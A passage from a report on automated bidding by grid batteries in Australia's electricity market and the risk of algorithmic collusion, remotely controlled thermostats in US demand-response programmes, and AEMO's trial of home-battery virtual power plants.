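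*Beyond Human Intervention* warns that companies may introduce better conventional pricing models at the same time as learning software, which makes it hard for such studies to show which one raised profits. Petrol stations also differ from batteries because they post prices directly to drivers, while battery operators submit offers to an auction and have to decide when to use a limited store of energy. The German result makes algorithmic collusion more plausible in general but is weak evidence about batteries.

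People can also collude tacitly without algorithms. The AEMC cites Byrne and de Roos's study of petrol retailers in Perth, where BP led price increases and competitors learned to follow. Margins rose by up to 57% between 2010 and 2015. A public scheme that gave each retailer detailed information about the others' prices made it easier to coordinate.

### Why the AEMC considers the NEM vulnerable

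The September 2025 AEMC staff paper argues that the NEM has most of the features that help companies collude. One megawatt-hour is the same as any other, so companies compete almost entirely on price. Customers cut their use very little when prices rise. New plants are expensive and slow to connect, and the ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of the electricity in 2023. Competitors also meet in the market every five minutes and can learn a great deal about each other. Some software companies use AEMO's published data on the limits of the network to show clients roughly how much each competitor will produce for the rest of the day.

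The AEMC describes a low-risk way for generators to raise prices. Several could each move a small share of their capacity from cheap price bands to expensive ones. If enough of them did this, the price would rise on everything they sold, and if a competitor did not go along, each would lose sales on only that small share.

Economists disagree about whether the NEM's practice of paying every seller the same price helps or hinders collusion. The AEMC argues that it discourages collusion compared with paying each company its own offer, which would give companies more to gain from working out each other's bids. But *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) cites work by Fabra suggesting that a single price can make collusion easier to sustain. If one company keeps the price high by holding back, the others can sell everything they have at that price, so they gain little by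 undercutting it.

Fixed-price contracts reduce a company's incentive to keep market prices high. A company that has already sold 80% of its output at a fixed price gains from a higher market price only on the other 20%. The AEMC expects contracts to reduce the risk overall, but warns that a long period of high prices would eventually push up contract prices too.

The AEMC describes the policy problem as a "trilemma": waiting for collusion to happen is unacceptable, detecting it may be too expensive, and banning pricing algorithms would lose their benefits.

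The paper therefore favours making collusion harder in advance. Its proposals include:

- publishing only the information that companies need to bid efficiently, for example by delaying the release of past bids
- making it easier for new companies to enter the market
- encouraging customers to use less when prices are high
- asking participants to mark bids made with AI or automatic rebidding software
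- setting up a working group with the competition regulator and the AER.

Publishing less data would also hinder the researchers and journalists who use it to find suspicious bids, and any delay would slow their work.

### The vendors' reply

Some researchers have linked battery software to this debate. Eschenbaum notes that Abada and Lambin used Tesla's Autobidder as the motivating example for their 2023 study of storage in electricity markets. The companies that sell the software reject the comparison with learning programs.

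Fluence (2026) told the Australian government that its Mosaic software is an optimiser that uses learned price forecasts and works within fixed limits. Fluence says this differs fundamentally from reinforcement learning, which it considers impractical for batteries because programs trained that way cannot reliably obey limits such as warranty conditions. As described earlier, Tesla also says Autobidder works within limits that people set.

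If these descriptions are accurate, the Q-learning experiments are weak evidence about today's products. A program that forecasts tomorrow's price and optimises against it cannot learn that punishing a rival with a price war would change how the rival bids. But Fluence's argument about warranty limits is less convincing as a prediction about future products. Google's cooling software for commercial buildings learned from experience and still checked every action against fixed limits, so a vendor of bidding software could do the same.

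A learned forecast can also reflect some effects of competitors' behaviour. If batteries hold back on most evenings and the price reaches $300, a model trained on those evenings will forecast $300, and its users will hold back as well. Unlike the punishments in the simulation, this would not stop anyone from undercutting. A single owner could profit by selling earlier, and over time the lower prices would correct the forecast.

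Outsiders cannot confirm most of what the vendors say about their products. AEMO's data shows each battery's bids and output but not the forecast, the owner's settings or the software's objective. Fluence says a trader's own rebids can be indistinguishable from automated ones.

Fluence and the AEMC also disagree about how closely people supervise the software. Fluence says every plant has a team of traders with at least one person on duty at all times. AEMC staff had heard that some companies using auto-bidders had no trader on duty overnight, which would break the rules. The AEMC describes this as anecdotal, and Fluence gives no staffing records.

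Access to the code would help only partly. The AEMC cites research by Courthoud suggesting that a program's inputs do not reveal whether it can learn to collude. Courthoud also considered testing programs by making companies retrain them from scratch, but thought this too costly to require. A more practical check might be to run a copy of the software in a simulated market, add a competitor that undercuts it, and see whether the software punishes that competitor.

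### One vendor serving competing owners

The vendors say that battery ownership is becoming more diverse. Fluence estimated that companies new to such bidding would control about 40% of the NEM's large-battery capacity by the end of 2027. Tesla argues that the real concern is concentrated ownership of flexible plants in general, and that batteries have more varied owners than gas plants.

Bidding software is more concentrated. Eschenbaum, an economist at the consultancy Swiss Economics, matched 42 batteries to 11 suppliers. Autobidder and Mosaic ran two-thirds of the capacity whose supplier he could identify.

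Similar bids do not show that the software is bidding to benefit its clients as a group. If it forecasts a shortage at 7 pm, it will save energy in every client's battery, even if it calculates each client's profit separately. Eschenbaum therefore tested whether batteries' bids reduced their own profit to protect other clients of the same vendor.

He used data from April 2025 to February 2026 to look at capacity that batteries had priced too high to sell. For each case, he moved some of that capacity to the market-clearing price and recalculated prices and profits. He also estimated what the stored energy would have been worth later.

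Suppose such a change would have earned a battery's owner another $40 but lowered the market price slightly, costing other owners on the same software $50. Software that serves only the first owner should make the sale. If it gives the other owners' profits a weight of λ, it will hold back when

40 − 50λ ≤ 0

which means that λ is at least 0.8. A λ of 0 means that the software ignores the vendor's other clients, and a λ of 1 means that it treats their profits as equal to the owner's.

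Eschenbaum's estimate of λ was close to 1, but only during the evening peak and only when one vendor ran between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. Below 30%, he found no sign that the software protected other clients. Above 70%, too much of the capacity belonged to a single owner for the test to work. He found no sign of this protection in frequency services.

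He estimated the cost to consumers at $5.5 million a year. This is small for the NEM, but the estimate holds all other bids constant and covers a period with fewer batteries than now.

As one check, Eschenbaum formed 500 comparison groups from batteries with different vendors, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did. The effect was concentrated in rebids made within 15 minutes of dispatch, when short-term price forecasts are accurate, and it disappeared in bids made more than an hour ahead. This makes it less likely that the batteries held back because of a bad forecast.

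The result still depends heavily on Eschenbaum's estimate of what stored energy was worth. That value depends on prices later in the evening, which are harder to forecast than prices in the next quarter of an hour. If a vendor's software overestimated those later prices, it could make all the vendor's clients hold back together by mistake. Eschenbaum argues that the errors would have to be implausibly large, but the study is a preprint by one author, who could not inspect the software. He also assumes that owners rarely override the software's bids, whereas Fluence says its customers often do. Fluence and Tesla wrote their submissions about seven months before the study appeared, so the submissions do not respond to it.

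Still, this evidence about batteries is more direct than that from the learning experiments, and it suggests a different remedy. If a vendor's share matters more than how sophisticated its software is, regulators could track that share in each region, as they already do with ownership. The independent checks that Tesla has proposed could also help. An examiner could run the software for one battery, add the vendor's other clients to the simulated market, and see whether the bids change in ways that the owner's profit cannot explain.

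The study also gives some support to the AEMC paper's warning against publishing information that could reveal a competitor's ability to store or generate electricity. In July 2025 AEMO began publishing how much energy each region's batteries had stored in the latest five minutes, and each battery's level from the day before. After the change, the bids of batteries with the same vendor became more alike, but batteries also saved their energy more effectively for times of shortage. Regulators would lose that benefit if they withheld the data.

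### Rules that a rival can predict

Simple programs can raise prices without any learning. In 2011, two Amazon sellers used pricing programs for a textbook called *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 1.27 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each time both programs updated, the prices rose by nearly 27%, and the higher price eventually reached US$23 million.

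The programs followed two multiplication rules that looked harmless but produced an absurd price when they reacted to each other. Fluence describes the software as an AI model that is hard to interpret, which doesn't fit such simple rules well. The AEMC calls the episode a simple example of algorithmic collusion, but that doesn't fit well either, because it is hard to see who could have profited from a price that no buyer would pay.

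In an electricity market, a rival could profit from such habits. The AEMC warns that competitors may "decode" a program's strategy by watching it repeatedly. Suppose a battery always saves its energy when AEMO forecasts a high price for 7 pm. AEMO bases its forecast on the bids already submitted, so a gas plant could raise the forecast by rebidding its 7 pm capacity at the price cap. The battery would then hold back at 6 pm, which would raise the price the gas plant receives at that time. Shortly before 7 pm, the plant could move its capacity back to a lower-priced band.

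The gas plant's owner would probably be breaking the ban on misleading bids, and the battery's owner would have done nothing wrong. An investigator would need to look for false signals from the gas plant. The battery's owner could protect itself by using several forecasts or varying its response.

### Ordinary market power

A large company may be able to raise prices without help from competitors. Suppose it owns a battery that could sell another 50 MWh for a profit of $10,000. If this sale lowered the market price by $40 per MWh while the company's other plants were selling 400 MWh, those plants would earn $16,000 less. The company would therefore make more money by holding the battery back, while an owner with only the battery would sell.

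The AER found a pattern consistent with this in its August 2026 report. When supplies were tight in New South Wales in 2025, batteries owned by companies with other plants offered less capacity at low prices than independently owned batteries did. The companies' contracts and retail customers also affect how they bid, so the pattern does not prove that they were trying to raise prices. But the AER said that supply conditions did not seem to fully explain some companies' behaviour, which "may represent the exercise of market power".

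This is compatible with the regulator's overall finding of no sustained market power across the NEM, because brief episodes are not enough under the law to conclude that competition is ineffective. Competition had improved overall as new companies built batteries, which appeared to be making very high prices less frequent. It remained weaker in the evening and overnight, and in regions cut off by limits on the power lines.

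The overall finding does not contradict Eschenbaum's result either, since a market could be competitive overall even with an effect confined to some evening intervals. The AER also listed manipulation and collusion among the risks of automated rebidding, which already makes companies' conduct harder for it to assess. In future reports, it plans to look more closely at how companies bid all their plants together and whether their bids affect contract prices.

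Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC (2026), considers concerns about this last kind of conduct valid. A company could lose money on its spot market bids but gain more from their effect on its contracts. The ACCC treats such manipulation as a separate problem from reduced competition, because a company can distort a price without weakening its competitors.

### Whether the law covers it

Competition law deals most easily with software that carries out a human agreement. In one American case, sellers on Amazon agreed to fix prices and used similar algorithms to do it. A court fined one of them, Topkins, US$20,000 and gave him three years' probation.

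The law is less certain when companies have made no agreement. Chan (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion and Australian Competition Law*, argues that Australian law does not adequately prohibit collusion that programs learn by themselves. The courts have looked for communication between companies before finding that they acted together, and programs can learn to keep prices high without any. The separate ban on misusing market power targets what one company does alone, so neither rule might cover learned collusion. No Australian court had tested the question when Chan wrote. Fluence's assurance that the law already prohibits collusion does not settle it, because the law may not recognise learned collusion as collusion.

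Chan acknowledges that some scholars doubt the problem will become widespread. Schwalbe argues that algorithms need communication to collude on a large scale, and that the risk is limited to markets with few sellers, similar products, high transparency and frequent transactions. Chan replies that the NEM's rules create many of these conditions.

He proposes that generators notify the ACCC when they use or change such algorithms, and that AEMO publish less about individual bids. He also wants to widen the legal definition of a "concerted practice", in which competitors act together without a formal agreement. According to the AEMC, a regulator could then rely on economic analysis of the prices, together with proof that a company knew about the conduct and took no reasonable steps to prevent it.

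The AEMC doubts that notification would work smoothly. A company may not know whether an update has changed how its software competes, and the ACCC could receive too many reports or too few. The proposed test of knowledge might be easier to apply to owners who share a vendor. An owner may be unable to tell what a program has learned, but it can ask the vendor which competitors use the same software and whether their profits affect its own battery's bids.

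## Thermostats and other appliances adjusted remotely

Companies that use bidding software own large plants and can employ people to supervise it. Households that enrol a thermostat in a demand response programme also let software act for them, usually in return for a small payment, but few are likely to study the terms. In Texas in 2021 and Colorado in 2022, customers complained publicly when they found out how much control they had given away, and some denied having agreed to it.

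### From the utility's signal to the thermostat

An event usually begins when a utility expects very high demand or has lost a power station. The utility notifies an aggregator, whose software sends instructions to the enrolled devices, often through the thermostat makers' own servers. These messages can use OpenADR, an open standard that gives utilities, aggregators and equipment a common format for details such as an event's start time and length. Utility staff may decide to call the event, but nobody approves the change in each home.

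OMPA, a public power authority in Oklahoma, describes a simple version in its programme terms. Customers receive notice of an event by text message, in an app or on the thermostat. If the thermostat allows it, OMPA cools the house by an extra 2°F beforehand. The event lasts no more than three hours, and the thermostat then returns to normal.

When an event raises a thermostat's set point from 72°F to 76°F, the air conditioner stays off until the house warms to 76°F, then runs just enough to hold that temperature. Much of the reduction in demand therefore comes early in the event. Afterwards, the air conditioner has to run more than usual to cool the house back to 72°F. When thousands of homes do this at the same time, demand can surge, a problem covered in a later section.

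Utilities can also switch air conditioners off and on at intervals. Xcel Energy's *AC Rewards Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers* gives the example of 15 minutes off followed by 15 minutes on. Switching at fixed intervals does not by itself limit how warm the house gets, whereas a raised set point does if the air conditioner can keep up.

CPS Energy, the utility in San Antonio, could cut demand by 128 MW using about 150,000 thermostats, according to Mulder (2021), in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*. That is about 0.85 kW per thermostat.

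### Estimating the savings

A meter records how much electricity a home used during an event, but not how much it would have used otherwise. Utilities have to estimate that amount, called the baseline, often by averaging the home's use at the same hours on recent similar days. If a home averaged 3 kW on those days and used 2 kW during the event, its estimated saving is 1 kW.

Utilities tend to call events on the hottest days, when a baseline averaged from recent days is too low. Suppose the home would have used 3.6 kW that afternoon, so the true saving was 1.6 kW. The utility can correct the baseline using the hours just before the event. If the home used 2.4 kW then instead of its usual 2 kW, the utility raises the baseline by the same 20%, to the correct 3.6 kW.

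Pre-cooling makes this correction inaccurate. If it pushes the home's use before the event to 3.2 kW, the utility raises the baseline by 60%, to 4.8 kW, and credits the home with a saving of 2.8 kW. Customers can also distort the figures. According to *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019), people in heating programmes may turn their thermostats up when they expect an event.

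A more reliable method is to leave a randomly chosen group of enrolled homes out of each event and compare their electricity use with that of the other homes. Both groups face the same weather, so the utility doesn't need to guess from earlier days how much the homes would have used without the event. The total reduction is smaller, however, because some enrolled homes don't take part.

Reducing peak demand is also different from saving energy. In the example, the home uses 4.8 kWh less over a three-hour event, but two hours of pre-cooling add 1.6 kWh. If cooling the house again afterwards takes another 2 kWh, the net saving is 1.2 kWh. The event can still be worthwhile, because the grid is short of power only during those three hours.

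### Texas, June 2021

In mid-June 2021 ERCOT asked Texans to save electricity and set their thermostats to 78°F. Some found that their thermostat settings had already changed. Karen Rogers told KPRC 2 that her family's home in Galveston had become noticeably hot (*Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely*, 2021). She checked the thermostat's activity log and found a "saving event" that the utility had started. The Fox News host Tucker Carlson later claimed that power companies were raising Texans' thermostats "without their permission".

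The programme, Smart Savers Texas, belonged to the aggregator EnergyHub. Its terms allowed temperature increases of up to 4°F, two to ten times a summer. Customers could opt out of any event from the thermostat or its app. In return for taking part, they entered a sweepstake for up to $5,000 towards their energy bills. EnergyHub told Mulder, who was writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that customers accepted the terms digitally and received emails about their application. Mulder rated Carlson's claim false.

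Customers had nevertheless misunderstood. One Houston family "woke up sweating" after their thermostat, which came with a home security system, rose to 78°F. Mulder could not find out why they didn't know about the programme. Chuck DeVore, a critic of such schemes at the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation, accepted that people had given permission but said most don't read the small print. He and EnergyHub therefore disagreed about how well a digital signature shows that customers understood what they had agreed to.

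Splitting the work between companies probably added to the confusion. CenterPoint Energy, the utility, told KPRC 2 that Texas law prevented it from offering such programmes directly to households. On 16 June CenterPoint instructed EnergyHub and other aggregators to begin an event, and EnergyHub changed the thermostats' set points. A customer might have enrolled through a thermostat maker's app and never dealt with either company.

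CenterPoint also said the event, from 2 to 5 pm, was one of two tests it ran each year. The test took place in the same week as ERCOT's public appeal, so customers could easily mistake it for an emergency measure.

In *Let's talk about Texas*, EnergyHub defended its programmes as "100% opt-in" and argued for higher payments so that more people would join. It estimated that only 1% of Texans took part in demand response. The company now offers a programme called Power Savers Texas. Under EnergyHub's sweepstake rules, customers who leave an event early don't receive the entry for that event.

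Under the same rules, some events can change a thermostat even when the customer has put it on hold, which normally keeps the temperature fixed. EnergyHub's 2026 terms for CPS Energy customers contain a similar provision. Customers can still opt out, but only by adjusting the thermostat again or contacting the company that manages it.

### Colorado, August 2022

On a Tuesday in August 2022, Xcel Energy prevented about 22,000 Colorado customers from overriding their thermostats for several hours. Tony Talarico told Denver7 (*Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*) that his partner's thermostat had locked at 78 or 79°F. Other customers reported homes as hot as 88°F. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. He said it was the first such lockout in the programme's six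 years.

The 22,000 figure matches the programme's total membership as reported by Boston 25 News, so it does not show how many people tried to change the temperature.

Xcel's Minnesota terms, filed with South Dakota's regulator in 2019, explicitly allow the company to lock customers' thermostats. Customers may leave "Voluntary Events" whenever they like but cannot leave "Mandatory Events". Xcel may call a mandatory event only during a Level 2 alert under NERC's rules, when a utility can no longer meet its customers' expected needs. Customers accept these terms by ticking a box online. The Colorado terms may have differed.

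Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock him out. Romine replied that customers had chosen to join in return for a $100 enrollment credit and $25 a year. But Thomas Nunley told Denver7 that he had never signed up or received a reward, and that Xcel had not returned his call after more than a week.

Customers can easily forget that they gave a utility permission to control their air conditioning. Lisa Bledsoe paid $99 for a technician when her house reached 80°F, then learned that nothing was wrong with the air conditioner. She was not in AC Rewards, but a decade earlier she had joined Saver's Switch, an older Xcel programme that switches air conditioners off and on directly.

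Xcel had good evidence before the lockout that customers misunderstood AC Rewards. Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes an evaluation of the 2020 season by the consultancy Guidehouse, which surveyed 54 newly enrolled customers about what they expected.

| | What new customers expected | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature change | Over half expected 2–3°F | 4°F |
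| Time of day | Only 10% expected the 3–7 pm window given on the website | Events between 2 and 8 pm |
| Notice | 42% expected an app message and 40% an email | Messages in the app and on the thermostat, but no emails |
| Pre-cooling | Most did not know about it | Two hours before each event |

Guidehouse recommended clearer information and suggested that Xcel consider a limit on indoor temperatures during events. In April 2022 Xcel promised better communication and closer analysis of temperatures. Guidehouse also advised Xcel to promote customers' control over their devices in its marketing. This made commercial sense, since other utilities reported that fear of losing control was the main barrier to enrolment, but it also made a lockout more likely to surprise people.

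Many of those affected were probably new to the programme. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports that AC Rewards gained more than 6,300 participants in the first nine months of 2022. It does not mention the lockout.

After the complaints, Romine agreed that Xcel should look for ways to communicate better, but he said Xcel might call more events if the heat continued. In 2024 Google told Xcel customers with its Nest thermostats that they would "always remain in control", but warned that "critical" events could come at any time of day. By August 2026 EnergyHub was promising Xcel customers on its enrolment page that they could "opt out of any event, any time". That promise would rule out another lockout, but an enrolment page is weaker evidence than the contract.

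Xcel still has reason to want a dependable response. According to *Electricity Demand Response*, a briefing for Colorado's legislature (O'Connor, 2026), the company recently projected a shortage of generating capacity, which it plans to meet partly with demand response. When heat coincided with a plant outage in August 2025, Xcel asked customers to use less electricity.

### How often people override

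*Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites a 2017 report by the consultancy Navigant, which found that up to 30% of households in remote-control programmes overrode the remote adjustments. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* reports override rates of up to 30% for an eight-hour event and 10% for a three-hour one. The two 30% figures may come from the same pilot, so they are weak evidence of a general rate. The lower rate for the shorter event suggests that people tolerate short interruptions better.

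Of the 220 Colorado customers who responded to Guidehouse's survey after events in 2020, only 97 knew there had been an event, and 44% of those said they had opted out. Guidehouse assumed that nobody else had, which put the opt-out rate at 20% of all respondents. The other 80% can't be counted as having accepted the change, because most of them didn't know there had been an event.

Customers' reports are also unreliable. Guidehouse sent the same kind of survey to 83 customers on a day without an event, and 13 said there had been one. Many also reported a change in comfort, though the evaluation gives their share as 34% in one place and nearly half in another. Some discomfort that customers blame on a programme may therefore have other causes.

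Most participants were content with the programme as a whole. About 90% expected to stay, and only 4% a year left. But they gave those answers before the lockout, when they could still opt out of any event that became uncomfortable. Their willingness to stay shows that they accepted adjustments they could reverse, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept a lockout.

A regulator in South Dakota asked Xcel why it should pay customers who could opt out. Xcel replied that it would track opt-outs and could change the terms for customers who abused the option, or remove them from the program. A utility can also plan for overrides by enrolling more homes. If 20% of homes opt out and the rest respond normally, it needs 25% more homes to get the same reduction. That costs more than locking thermostats, but customers keep the control they expected to have.

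Ecobee, a thermostat maker, lets customers set the largest temperature change they will accept, using a slider in its eco+ feature. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) found that 13.6% of 112,983 households had joined eco+, and about 80% of users allowed changes of 2°F or more. Choosing a number gives clearer consent than ticking a box, although customers may still feel differently about their choice on a hot afternoon.

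Utilities can also ask people to make the change themselves, as Britain's household scheme, covered later, often does. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) examined such an appeal in Michigan over two days in late January. Thermostats in 3,036 homes there averaged 67.1°F, 1.6°F lower than in 9,221 comparison homes. The two groups may already have differed before the appeal, so the gap does not measure the appeal's effect. According to the study, people who own smart thermostats and share their data may also respond more than the average household.

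An automated event can change every enrolled thermostat by 4°F, whether or not customers hear an appeal. That makes the initial response more predictable, but the Michigan figures cannot show how much larger the final reduction would be, because they come from winter heating and some customers in an automated programme would override the change.

### Predicting who will object

Some thermostats also make their own adjustments, which can be hard to tell apart from the utility's. Google says its Nest thermostats learn which temperatures people like, and ecobee uses its own algorithm to decide how to pre-cool a home. Several AC Rewards participants told Guidehouse that they could not distinguish the utility's events from the ordinary energy-saving adjustments made by ecobee's eco+ software. Another utility found that customers enrolled in both demand response and this kind of energy-saving programme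 were more likely to leave demand response.

Data on past overrides could also help an aggregator choose which homes to adjust. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* analysed about 27,000 thermostats to study when people override settings and by how much. An aggregator could use a model fitted to such data to avoid adjusting homes where people are likely to be uncomfortable, and to make longer adjustments in homes where people rarely override them.

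People may rarely override a remote adjustment because they are comfortable, because they are out, or because they don't know they can. A model trained only on overrides would treat all these households alike and could keep choosing the ones that understand the programme least. The override rate would then fall, and the aggregator might take that as consent. To find out whether customers did consent, it would have to ask them what they had noticed and whether they knew how to stop an adjustment.

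## The home-battery fleet in South Australia

An aggregator can use a home battery far more often than it can turn down a household's air conditioning, because the battery can charge, discharge and send power to the grid without anyone in the house noticing. One of Australia's first large fleets of home batteries began in South Australian public housing in 2018. AEMO closely measured it and seven smaller fleets between 2019 and 2021.

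### From the house to the market

A home battery mainly stores surplus solar power during the day and supplies the household in the evening, and it can do this without outside instructions. In the final report on its virtual power plant trial, AEMO (2021) found that this routine dominated the behaviour of all eight fleets.

The aggregator's software estimates how much energy the batteries will have to spare, plans when to charge and discharge them, and decides how much to offer the market. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 batteries of 5 kW each, or 5 MW in total. If 100 are offline and another 100 are nearly empty, the aggregator can count on 4 MW and might sell 3.7 MW to leave a margin. When two units at the Callide coal power station in Queensland tripped in January 2021, real fleets had similar margins, with 2–10% more capacity available than they had sold.

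Each battery receives instructions over the home's wifi or a mobile network. Many aggregators control their batteries centrally, but Tesla's Autobidder sends price forecasts and other data to each Powerwall, Tesla's home battery, and software on the battery partly controls what it does. A Powerwall that loses its connection can therefore keep operating for a while.

An internet connection is too unreliable for emergencies, so each battery measures grid frequency itself and responds without an instruction, as Hornsdale does. The aggregator sells this standby service in advance. Tesla's home batteries used a droop of 0.7% (0.35 Hz on a 50 Hz grid), so they reached full power after a much smaller change in frequency than Hornsdale, where the droop was 0.85 Hz. Some other brands switch fully on at a set frequency. The German manufacturer sonnen staggered the switching so that its fleet's total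 response grew with the size of the disturbance.

Local voltage can override a battery's response to the wider grid. When many homes on a street export power together, the voltage rises. In one example from Tesla, a battery was responding to a frequency disturbance when the voltage at the house reached 250 volts. Its inverter cut the response and used the capacity to hold the voltage down. An aggregator has to allow for such cuts when it decides how much to sell.

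Finally, meters record each battery's response so that AEMO can check whether the fleet delivered what it sold. AEMO pays the aggregator, which usually passes some of the money on to households as bill credits or a higher price for the electricity they export.

### A tenth of the planned solar

Tesla led the South Australian project with state government support and installed more than 6,500 solar and battery systems in public housing, according to Energy Consumers Australia's *Why households adopt batteries and why many aren’t joining a VPP* (2026). Renew Economy's *AGL buys VPP from Tesla* describes a much bigger original plan to connect 250 MW of rooftop solar.

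In September 2019 the fleet became the first to join AEMO's trial, through the electricity retailer Energy Locals. By August 2021 it had registered 16 MW for frequency services. AGL, one of Australia's largest energy companies, bought the fleet in July 2025. The fleet then had about 7,000 Powerwalls with a combined output of 37 MW, along with 25 MW of solar, according to pv magazine's *AGL acquires virtual power plant from Tesla in Australia* (2025). AGL planned to add 400 batteries that year and combine the fleet with its virtual power plant in the eastern states.

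The sale put the tenants' batteries under the control of a company that also owns power stations, including the Barker Inlet gas plant. Such a company can sometimes earn more by holding a battery back to raise the electricity price, although 37 MW is too little to move the price much on most days. In 2021 AEMO had written that the industry would need a way to handle customers' transfers between operators, but it left open whether those customers should have to give explicit consent first.

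### Emergencies and three faults

No fleet of home batteries was selling frequency services in the NEM when AEMO designed its trial in 2018. At the time, state programmes aimed for up to 700 MW of home batteries that could join virtual power plants by 2022. The trial ended with about 7,150 customers and 31 MW of capacity, 27 MW of it in South Australia.

The fleets nevertheless had won 3% of the market for contingency services by April 2021, up from 0.6% a year earlier. Fleets in South Australia earned almost all the revenue, much of it in short bursts. Over six days in March 2021, when equipment outages left the state short of one service, its fleets earned AU$685,000 from that service.

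AEMO judged home batteries "highly effective" at contingency services. They responded to several large disturbances, including the Kogan Creek failure on 9 October 2019, but in three other events a fleet delivered less than it had sold.

The first was on 16 November 2019, when South Australia lost its connection to the other states. A firmware upgrade had changed the frequency settings on some of the Tesla fleet's batteries, so fewer than expected had the right settings. Tesla had corrected the similar fault at Hornsdale two days earlier. Afterwards, the fleet's operator began checking every battery's settings daily.

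In late January 2020 the state was cut off again and its frequency rose too high. The Tesla fleet should have been charging to bring it down, but the energy price was also high, so batteries were discharging to earn money. Each response made sense for the market it served, but the software hadn't been programmed clearly enough to prioritise one over the other. The fleet now ignores energy prices whenever frequency leaves its normal band.

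The third fault came from a misplaced decimal point. When a unit at the Loy Yang A coal power station in Victoria tripped on 31 March 2021, a fleet that AEMO did not name had its droop set to 7% instead of 0.7%. Until a battery reaches full power, that setting produces a tenth of the intended response. The fleet's operator has since added safeguards against changing the droop without AEMO's approval, which Hornsdale's owner did not have in 2019.

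Better forecasting would not have prevented any of these faults. Two were wrong settings and one was a missing priority.

Communication failures were more routine. At times, problems with home wifi or mobile networks left up to 30% of a fleet out of contact. These batteries could still respond to changes in grid frequency, but the aggregator could not see how much energy they held or correct a bad setting.

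### Plans that the fleets did not follow

AEMO asked each operator to forecast when its batteries would charge and discharge, then compared the forecasts from four South Australian fleets with those from three large solar farms.

| Time ahead | Average error, solar farms | Average error, battery fleets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2% | 12% |
| 1 hour | 4% | 12% |
| 4 hours | 5% | 12% |
| 24 hours | 5% | 13% |

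The solar forecasts improved closer to the time they covered, but the battery forecasts barely changed. An aggregator knows a lot about what its batteries are doing now, so its forecast for the next five minutes should be much better than its forecast for tomorrow. AEMO said that the forecasts did not keep up with the batteries' changing charge and that the fleets did not follow their plans. The flat plans sent to ERCOT for Texas batteries in May 2026 caused a similar problem on a much larger scale.

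On 14 March 2021, a transmission line was out of service and AEMO needed to keep the demand met by South Australia's larger power stations above 400 MW. The fleets charged less that afternoon than they had forecast, and that demand fell below the limit. The fleets had 27 MW of batteries, so the shortfall in charging was small. If a 500 MW fleet fell short of its planned charging by 12% of its capacity, the gap would be 60 MW, which would be harder for AEMO to absorb.

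The fleets also responded weakly to prices. When prices passed AU$10,000 per MWh, only three of the seven fleets that AEMO examined responded, and the most responsive did so about 39% of the time. Some customers' contracts restricted how the operator could use their batteries, and batteries ran out of energy during long price spikes. In its planning models, AEMO had assumed that coordinated batteries would respond with perfect foresight.

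These results are more than five years old, and the operators were still developing their software at the time. During the trial they became better at charging the batteries by day and discharging them in the evening, and several told AEMO that they intended to give prices more attention.

A single battery larger than 5 MW has to take part in AEMO's five-minute dispatch, but in 2021 a virtual power plant did not have to, even if it grew beyond 100 MW. A voluntary scheme for virtual power plants to join dispatch was due to start in May 2027, according to PV Tech's *Virtual power plants in Australia to compete with large-scale generators from 2027*.

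### What AEMO changed

The trial soon led AEMO to change how it registers home batteries. AEMO had treated a house as a place that only consumes electricity, so an aggregator had to register a second time, as a generator, to get credit for power that a battery exported during an emergency. From December 2019, AEMO counted a battery's full swing from charging to exporting, inside and outside the trial.

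Metering was harder to settle. The ordinary rules for the fastest service required a measurement every 50 milliseconds at or near each home's connection to the grid. Most home batteries record less often, and a measurement at the connection also includes the household's appliances and solar panels. In the trial, AEMO accepted one reading a second from each battery, along with one high-speed meter for each fleet in each region.

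In a 2021 draft decision, AEMO proposed returning to the stricter rules because it worried that one-second readings could miss rapid swings in a battery's output. It was still considering objections when it published its final trial report that September. The stricter rules would make faults easier to find but small batteries more expensive to enrol.

AEMO also shut down the data feeds it had built for the trial, so it lost its real-time data on the fleets just after concluding that it needed such data. It planned to propose a rule change creating a voluntary data-sharing scheme, and recommended considering whether to make the scheme compulsory for larger fleets.

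### Sharing the local wires

AEMO's dispatch engine accounts for the limits of the high-voltage network but not those of the wires in suburban streets. South Australian homes could normally export no more than 5 kW, whether or not the local wires were busy. SA Power Networks, which runs those wires, worked with Tesla to test export limits that changed with conditions and could rise to 10 kW.

On 2 March 2020, one house was already exporting about 4 kW of solar power when grid frequency fell. Its battery added 3.8 kW, raising the house's exports to 7.8 kW. Under the fixed 5 kW limit, it could have added only about 1 kW. Each home went back to that limit if Tesla's system lost contact with the network company's.

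Project EDGE extended this idea to several aggregators. AEMO ran it between 2020 and 2023 with the network company AusNet and the aggregator Mondo. AusNet calculated a "dynamic operating envelope" for each customer. The University of Melbourne's *Project EDGE* defines this as a time-varying limit on imports or exports that aggregators must obey. Each aggregator then submitted an offer covering charging and discharging, and AEMO sent back an instruction for the whole fleet.

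Suppose an aggregator has 1,000 homes and the network company, to protect its wires, limits each to exporting 3 kW. The aggregator can then offer up to 3 MW. If AEMO accepts 2 MW to balance the grid, the aggregator chooses which batteries supply it. The network company doesn't choose who sells, and AEMO doesn't control any of the batteries. According to AEMO's *Project EDGE Final Report Webinar*, the system that passed data between them did not control customers' devices either.

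Three aggregators, AusNet and AEMO coordinated in real time, and AEMO's *Project EDGE Reports* concluded that the approach was technically feasible. However, AEMO was assessing a project it had helped to run, and a trial with three aggregators doesn't show how well the arrangement would work with dozens of companies competing for the same network capacity.

### Half a million batteries, few of them coordinated

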